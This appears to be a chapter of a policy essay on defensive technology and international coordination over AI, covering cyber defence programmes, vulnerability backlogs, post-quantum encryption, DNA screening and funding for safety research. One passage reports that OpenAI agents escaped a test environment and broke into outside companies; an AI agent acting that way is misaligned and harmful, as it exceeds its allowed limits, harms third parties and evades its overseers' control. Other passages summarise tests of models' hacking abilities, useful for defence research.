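No agreement on AI will stop everyone. A state may hide a few thousand chips, and a criminal group or a country that never signed may openly do what the parties have given up. Defensive technology reduces the harm such actors can do and so makes an imperfect agreement more tolerable. In the signing condition set out earlier, halving the harm from a breach was enough to change the decision from refusing to signing.

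Suppose 100 groups a year would attempt a destructive attack. An agreement stops 90 per cent of them, and a defence blocks 80 per cent of the remaining attacks. With only the agreement, 10 attacks succeed, with only the defence, 20 do, and with both, 2 do. Two successful attacks a year would be a great improvement if the attackers were stealing data, but far too many if each one could start a pandemic.

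### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has developed a general programme for technology that centres on defence. imToken, a cryptocurrency wallet company, traces it to his essay "My techno-optimism" of 27 November 2023. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism, with the "d" also standing for decentralisation and democracy. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a republished version of his follow-up post "d/acc: one year later", adds "differentiated" to the meanings of the "d".

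D/acc is narrower than differential technology development because it emphasises decentralisation. Unlike Bostrom, who wanted to promote surveillance, Buterin prefers defences that people can run themselves, such as encryption and air filters, because whoever controls a centralised defence could turn it against the people it protects. The idea has attracted some investment. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin for its podcast, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by his essay.

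Buterin does not expect defence to be enough in every case. In the 2025 post he considered a scenario in which AGI arrives in three years and superintelligence three years later, and concluded that people would have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protection. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he proposes first making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it causes and then, if something stronger proves necessary, enabling governments to impose a global "soft pause" through the hardware.

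As a fallback, Buterin's programme for defence includes a soft pause, which would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would require a demanding international agreement. Each industrial AI chip would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could use the system to shut down only a rival's data centres, which is one of the dangers of building controls into chips. But older chips would lack the mechanism, and manufacturers would have to start fitting it years before anyone knew whether it was needed.

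### Giving defenders access first

During 2026, frontier AI models became very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (working methods of using those flaws). This ability helps both attackers and defenders, so the leading developers tried to give it to defenders first.

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation an unreleased general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing the model on Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.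 In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, including organisations in power, water and healthcare.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access to Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the filters that screen ordinary users' security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research, including writing exploits. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests of this kind, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue members, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. Blue members could still get help with much everyday defensive work.

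GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company planned to give access for advanced security work first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue members. Other customers would get the model within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but with stricter safeguards. The defenders' head start was therefore mainly in using the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

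It is hard to tell who is a defender. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a start-up executive who studies security as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He asked the model to look for flaws in code he had examined before, and within two hours it found one that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it and the maintainers issued a patch. A criminal with a false identity might have got in the same way, but a stricter check could have excluded Justicz.

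The programmes are also small relative to the problem. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, while Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Cost is another obstacle, since Justicz spent about $5,000 finding several exploits. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators and community banks.

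Some public agencies have already used the models to get flaws fixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency found four vulnerabilities in software used by EU institutions, and that developers published fixes for all four. Poland's cybersecurity response team found six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes prevented attacks the team had observed. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its programme, so they don't indicate how often such work succeeds.

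### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A vulnerability remains dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. Anthropic found this out when it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's early figures, which Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

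| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible vulnerabilities found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge** | 97 | 629 |
| **Share of reports patched** | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 640 vulnerabilities a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. In May the company said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out the long waits for flaws that are still unpatched.

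The backlog overstates the number of real vulnerabilities because some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, found that 19 of the 34 reports he examined were not vulnerabilities. Checking false reports still takes time that maintainers could have spent on real ones. Fixes also protect users only once they are installed, and Anthropic does not count installations.

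*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is much more critical. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own total is 629. The ledger's figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic. VulnCheck also found about 1,650 duplicates, which suggests that other people are finding many of the same flaws. That makes Anthropic's contribution smaller, but some of those people may have got the flaws fixed.

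VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, or 0.45 per cent, and questioned whether the rest were much use to them. However, successful defence would also keep the number low, and attackers use few vulnerabilities of any kind. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, or 0.2 per cent, had reached the US government's list of those known to be exploited. VulnCheck uses its own list, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that Anthropic's discoveries were unusually harmless.

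Companies can fix vulnerabilities faster when they control the code. Anthropic says that customers of its scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using one of its public models, largely because they were repairing their own software. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to November, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025. Customers' administrators then have to test and install them. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This saves time, but a faulty patch could break a system or introduce another flaw.

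### How long the head start lasts

Controlled access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. The release date of a comparable open-weight model is a reasonable estimate of when that happens.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer open model, GLM-5.3. Barry used a different measure, so this estimate does not mean that the gap has started to widen again.

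The lag also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, another leading open model, far behind at developing exploits, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Open models did better when the company Vals tested them on breaking into simulated corporate networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model scored 73 per cent and OpenAI's most advanced restricted model scored 81 per cent. An attack using DeepSeek cost $2 to $3. Criminals often exploit flaws that others have already found, so a model that is weak at finding new ones can still be dangerous.

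Glasswing began in early April, so if open models trail by seven months, one comparable to Mythos Preview would have been due in early November. By then maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A seven-month lead was useful to Mozilla, which could fix hundreds of flaws in one release, but too short for many volunteer projects.

An agreement on release could lengthen defenders' lead. Developers would test a model's hacking abilities before publishing its weights. If the model exceeded an agreed threshold, they would wait until defenders had been using a comparable model for a fixed time. An extra six months would extend a lag of four to seven months to one of 10 to 13. But at 100 patches a month, maintainers would fix only about 600 more flaws, less than a seventh of the November backlog. The delay would be much more useful if maintainers also had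 help checking reports and writing patches.

An agreement not to publish the weights of such models would be easier to negotiate because few developers can train them, and publication is easy to detect. But a breach would be irreversible. Sandberg attributes the failure of American encryption controls in the 1990s partly to how easily people could copy algorithms and code across borders, and model weights are just as easy to copy. An agreement without China would achieve little, since Chinese companies developed the open-weight models GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi. By complying, these companies would give up an important way of attracting users, while their American competitors mostly sell access to closed models.

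Delaying open models would also harm some defenders. Open models are cheap, and small organisations can use them without applying to OpenAI or Anthropic for access. Security professionals have already complained to Fernholz that they face restrictions while attackers use open models with the safeguards removed. A fair agreement would therefore have to give many more defenders access to closed models during the delay.

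Opinion on open models may be shifting. In October 2026, people began to talk about "Black October" after a run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his advocacy of open models. He thought the strain on emergency response teams might show that the system was working, since more people were repairing the internet, but he expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

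### Replacing encryption before quantum computers arrive

Cryptographers have had decades to prepare for quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly solve the problems that most public-key encryption depends on, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to submit replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA create digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a software update.

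ML-KEM hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers (3, 5), and that arithmetic wraps round at 17, as hours do at 12. Multiplying the numbers by 2 and 7 and adding the results gives 41, which wraps round to 7. The owner publishes the multipliers 2 and 7 with the answer 8 instead of 7. Anyone could recover the secret from two exact equations, but the errors build up when an attacker combines many inexact ones. The version that most web browsers use hides 768 numbers and wraps round at 3,329. Nobody knows a fast way to solve such a system, even with a quantum computer.

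Starting early also gave researchers time to find flaws in proposed replacements. The candidate SIKE had survived several rounds of NIST's selection process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many systems now combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

The work is urgent even though no existing quantum computer can break current encryption, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the migration to new encryption takes *y* years, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer is *z* years away, some data will be exposed if

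*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital needs to keep its records secret for 20 years, its migration to new encryption will take 10 years, and a quantum computer able to break its current encryption arrives in 15. Records sent just before the migration ends should stay secret until year 30, but a spy who intercepted them could read them from year 15. It is already too late for the hospital to protect all its records, but each year it cuts from the migration reduces the exposure.

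Estimates of *z* are uncertain. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common form of encryption, RSA with 2,048-bit keys, would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million without relying on any improvement in hardware. Existing machines were still far smaller and less reliable than the attack would require.

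Government timetables allow years for the migration. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would discourage the use of 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow all the vulnerable methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, finish their most important changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. The US National Security Agency requires most new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027.

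Web browsers have adopted post-quantum key agreement quickly. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, reported that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used it. A few companies did most of this by updating their browsers and servers, and most users didn't have to do anything. Signatures have been slower to change, partly because the new ones are larger. A common older signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420. Forging signatures also requires a quantum computer at the time of the attack, so organisations can replace them later than key agreement. Equipment that is hard to update, such as industrial controllers, may take longest.

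Even the switch to post-quantum cryptography needed some coordination, because two computers can use a new method only if both support it. NIST's standards gave companies around the world a common set of methods to adopt. Coordinating on a standard was easier than restraining a rival, because a company that adopts the standard protects its own customers. Defenders also benefited from Shor's precise description of the threat. Those defending against AI-enabled hacking know much less about what the next model will be able to do, and they have only months of lead time.

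### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Someone could try to obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen this way, so many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. This defence works only if other suppliers screen their orders too.

The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has said that its members represent about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened perfectly and the rest not at all, a buyer choosing at random each time would have a 20 per cent chance of avoiding screening on the first attempt and a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of avoiding it at least once in five attempts. If 95 per cent screened, the chance in five attempts would fall to 23 per cent. In either case,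 a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed on the first attempt.

The last few suppliers are therefore the most important, and they may also gain the most by not screening, since a supplier that doesn't screen can offer a cheaper and faster service. Suppliers could make repeated attempts riskier by telling one another about suspicious orders, but they would need rules for protecting customers' confidential research.

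Screening is also imperfect. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested it, with the approval of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, by placing disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent the fragments. Although the suppliers broke no law and making a virus from the fragments would still take considerable skill, the result suggests that membership of a screening scheme is a poor measure of protection.

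AI has also made it harder to screen for harmful proteins. Researchers led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign 72 such proteins on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants that might keep the original function. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening software missed many of them. They had told the software's developers before publishing, and the updated programs detected about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Giving defenders access first was a small success here, and the update went better than many software repairs because only a few groups had to install it.

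Universal screening is important, but at the end of 2025 neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In 2024 the United States decided that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but private buyers could still go elsewhere. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory rules in December 2025 as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

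If one country required DNA suppliers to screen orders, buyers could still order from another. Importing countries could follow the Montreal Protocol's example and refuse DNA from suppliers that do not screen, although small packages of DNA are much harder to inspect than shipments of refrigerators. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, would have to build screening into the equipment. Checking the machines would be easier than catching every forbidden use, as with oil tankers.

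### Defences that work without universal adoption

Other biological defences, such as early detection, are useful even if most of the world ignores them. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in samples from waste water or airline passengers, which may reveal a new pathogen before doctors recognise an unusual illness. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier lets health officials begin their response with one-eighth as many infections.

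A single country can benefit from building a system to detect pathogens, but the benefits are greater if countries share what they find. They may hesitate to do so. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments restricted travel from southern Africa. An agreement that compensated countries for such losses would make detection more valuable.

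Air disinfection works in any room where someone installs it. Filters remove airborne pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate them. Engineers compare these methods by how much fresh air would have the same effect. If ventilation changes the air in a room twice an hour and lamps add the equivalent of ten more changes an hour, the concentration of live pathogens falls to 2/12, or one-sixth, of what it was.

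In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and used far-UVC, ultraviolet light that barely penetrates human skin. The light reduced live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. Results in ordinary buildings are weaker because people also catch infections elsewhere. A trial of more conventional ultraviolet equipment in Australian aged-care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant reduction in its main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis found a modest decrease.

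Partial adoption can still slow an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, half of those infections would otherwise happen in rooms with disinfection equipment, and the equipment prevents 80 per cent of that half. Each person then infects 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 1.8 others. The epidemic still grows, but hospitals and vaccine manufacturers have more time. By contrast, a screening system that covers half of all suppliers does little to stop someone willing to look for the other half.

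### When defence cannot keep up

Defence falls behind when attackers can act before defenders can install protection. Patches can create this problem, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If attackers need 30 days to do this and users install the patch after 40, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 39 days unless users also move faster. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one criminal or state-backed operation in 2026 that no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack.

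AISI's tests also suggest that attacks are becoming cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned organisations to reassess their risks but did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat a well-defended network.

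The evidence does not establish that AI favours attackers overall. Defenders have found enormous numbers of flaws, and known attacks have used very few of them. At present, AI seems to help large software companies that can fix their products quickly and to hurt organisations that are slow to install updates. Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage, since developers can scan new code before attackers see it. That is plausible, but new models are still finding flaws in old code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that a new model found 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox even after Mozilla had searched it with several earlier generations of AI. Defenders may therefore need early access to each new model, not just one period of preparation.

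Organisations can reduce this dependence on speed. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, separating important systems and keeping good records of activity all limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. These measures are familiar and need no frontier AI, but each organisation has to put them in place.

Biology is more worrying than cybersecurity because a single failure could do far more harm and defenders cannot protect buildings by sending out a software patch. AI may help to design vaccines and improve screening software, but people still have to run clinical trials, manufacture doses and fit air-disinfection equipment. Protecting most of a country's schools, offices and public transport would probably take years. Until then, protection would depend mainly on limiting access to dangerous pathogens and biological AI capabilities.

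## Agreements that direct and pay for research

Private buyers pay for too little protective technology, such as air disinfection in schools, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Governments can agree to fund it together, so coordination can produce protective technology as well as depend on it.

### Ways to pay for protective technology

Governments can agree to do research jointly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments then agreed on stricter checks and brought the treaty into force in 1990. Having a narrow question with a measurable answer helped the scientists.

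In a pooled fund, several parties pay into one account and its managers choose the projects. The Multilateral Fund, which helps factories give up ozone-depleting chemicals, works this way. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccines against possible epidemics, started in 2017 with $460 million from three governments and two foundations. Most candidate vaccines fail, and pooling means that no funder has to rely on just one or two, though the managers still have to choose before anyone knows which will work.

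Prizes pay for results. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for programs that find and repair software flaws by themselves. In the final in August 2025, the programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. The top three teams shared $8.5 million. Teams earned points for repairs as well as discoveries, which directed their effort towards repair, where defenders are now falling behind. However, small teams need money long before a final, and DARPA had paid seven teams $2 million each after an earlier round.

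In a shared laboratory, the parties own the equipment together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, charges its members roughly in proportion to national income. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including the United States, China and Russia. The European Union bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly by making components. This arrangement gives every member industrial experience, but a late or faulty part from one member delays all the others. The members expected in 2006 that the reactor would start in 2016, but in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034.

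### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a written specification, on terms set before delivery. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than half a million young children a year. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to bring them to poor countries.

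Manufacturers competed to supply a target of 200 million doses a year. Gavi, an international organisation that finances vaccines for poor countries, and the countries themselves would pay no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund would add another $3.50 for the early doses, and each manufacturer's share of the fund matched its share of the target. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years could therefore receive 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, spread over its first 64 million doses. Its maximum income would be

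300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1.275 billion,

or $4.25 a dose, a small fraction of the American price. It earned the subsidy only on doses it delivered.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the programme helped immunise more than 150 million children and that the vaccines saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer was not a neutral judge, because he had helped develop the idea. The figures also include the vaccines' effect on some children who would have received them without the commitment.

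The commitment did little to create the first vaccines it bought. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer, which signed the first contracts in 2010, had improved versions almost ready. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that most of the money went to two profitable companies for products they had already developed. Kremer and his co-authors accept that the vaccine was nearly finished, but argue that the commitment mainly paid for factories. They compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines also differed in their suppliers and in when countries were ready to introduce them.

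A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India took much longer, winning World Health Organization approval at the end of 2019. The company offered it for about $2 a dose. The promise of a market may have encouraged the company, but research grants also helped. The case is therefore good evidence that a purchase commitment can expand the supply of a product that nearly exists, but only weak evidence that one can bring about a distant invention.

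The same distinction matters for AI. A government could write a specification for a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, hire engineers to attack it, and promise to buy 10,000 if they cannot defeat it. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for an aligned superintelligence, and a company paid for passing a poor test would work on passing it rather than on making the system aligned. Grants and shared laboratories suit that kind of research better, although funders then also pay for projects that fail.

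### When adoption no longer needs a treaty

Paying for an invention does not ensure that countries will use it. Suppose 100 identical countries could each adopt a clean technology. Each adoption costs the adopter 4.5 and gives every country, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. If all adopted, each would gain 100 − 4.5 = 95.5. But a country's own adoption costs it 4.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1, so none adopts.

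Five countries could sign a treaty and adopt together, gaining 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 each. None would leave, because the other four would then lose by continuing and would stop. A sixth country would not join, since it already gets 5 as a non-member and would get only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 as a member. The treaty would therefore last but produce only about 5 per cent of the possible gain.

Scott Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether a treaty on research could escape this trap. He modelled one agreement to develop a new technology jointly and another to adopt it. If few countries would adopt the technology, developing it is worth less, so a weak adoption treaty also reduces the incentive to fund research. Barrett concluded that the two treaties together would generally do little better than an ordinary treaty on emissions.

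He made an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt them. Suppose that in the example each other adopter lowers a country's cost by 0.1, down to some minimum. A country that sees 36 others using the technology then has a cost of 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9 and a benefit of 1, so it adopts out of self-interest, and the rest follow. A treaty that took effect only when 37 countries had ratified it would get them past this point without any country having to go first.

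Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw (2010) were more optimistic in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* In their model, the cost of adopting a breakthrough technology depends on how much countries spend on research, so a group of countries can spend enough to make adoption worthwhile for everyone, even without increasing returns.

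To continue the example, suppose research costing 300 lowers the cost of adoption from 4.5 to 0.9. All 100 countries adopt, and each gains 99.1 before paying for the research. Four countries could fund the research at 75 each and still gain 24.1 each. If one withdrew, the other three would have to pay 100 each, more than the 99.1 each would gain, so each of the four knows that the project depends on its contribution.

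Countries can still free-ride. The other 96 get the technology without paying, so every country would prefer to be one of them, and arguments about who should pay could delay the work for years. But only a few countries have to agree, and nobody has to police adoption afterwards. Solar power developed in roughly this way when Germany and a few other countries paid for much of the early market, though unlike the countries in the example, they could not know in advance how much spending would be enough.

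Adoption of an AI safety technology would be self-enforcing if the technology saved a developer more than it cost. Monitoring that stops a company's own agents from attacking other firms may already meet this condition. A method that slows a model down and mainly protects outsiders does not, so researchers would have to reduce the slowdown or governments would have to require the method. Verification devices are closer to Barrett's exception, because each government gains more from accepting them if its rival does too.

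### What a slowdown has to buy

An agreement that slows AI development also needs a way to use the extra time. Suppose a dangerous system is three years away and adequate protection would take six years at the present rate of work. A two-year slowdown would still leave protection a year late unless that work sped up.

| Protective work during the slowdown | Years of work complete when the danger arrives | Years still missing |
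|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3 | 3 |
| Continues at half the present rate | 4 | 2 |
| Continues at the present rate | 5 | 1 |
| Doubles | 7 | 0 |

If the work stops, the world will face the same danger two years later, no better prepared. Doubling the work is harder than doubling its budget, because experienced researchers are scarce and some of them need access to the most capable models.

The length of a slowdown depends on who takes part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal with a full treaty text, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Many kinds of protective work would barely have started after six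 months, which is one reason to want a global agreement.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, they advise governments to prepare for a long halt. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. After the halt, a cautious, globally monitored project would continue development.

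These conditions tie the length of the halt to progress in protection, which a fixed date would not do. But the main paper does not set a budget for the research or specify who would do it. It is also unclear how researchers could show that a method works on superintelligence when the treaty forbids training much more capable models. A long record of success on today's systems might not persuade people who expect new problems later.

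Some people hope that AI could do the alignment research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem, while a more capable system would be more dangerous to rely on. Developers would also have to trust the system or get useful work out of it without trusting it. This is a good argument against depending on automated research, but not against paying for existing models to do some of it during a halt.

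Proposals for joint projects are more specific about who would do the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models. It warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and that companies might not want to share their models. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, combines a 20-year ban on superintelligence with an international laboratory in which countries would pool their expertise. MacAskill's joint project would leave much AI development to companies and subsidise the kinds that help people manage risk.

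A laboratory can hire people and buy chips on the day a slowdown begins, whereas conditions for ending a halt only describe the result that research must achieve. The laboratory would still need such conditions, because member governments might otherwise treat it as a way to reach superintelligence first. ITER's slow construction suggests that a new international laboratory could take longer to build than a short pause would last, so governments would do better to start by funding existing groups.

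### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began to ask publicly for this preparation. On 4 June Anthropic became the first of these companies to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

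A week later, employees of several companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wanted governments to coordinate on research into the tools for a later agreement, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed.

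Most employees did not sign, and xAI was notably absent. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Neither endorsement came with a sum of money.

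The companies had practical reasons for involving the government. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the companies wanted government-backed checks that they were all slowing down under the same rules. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also mentioned competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

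The signatories disagreed about what should come next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

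This breadth of opinion makes the letter good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence that they would agree to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the treaty proposal, criticised the wording for playing down the risk of extinction. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would control a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi accepted some of this but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. If Soares is right, the tools would be useful mainly because they would make it possible to stop.

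### Promises from companies and governments

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* by Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), published on 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" without waiting for the federal government. Third parties would be able to verify the framework independently. The legislators did not specify a speed limit, penalties or a research budget, and said the framework should not replace government action.

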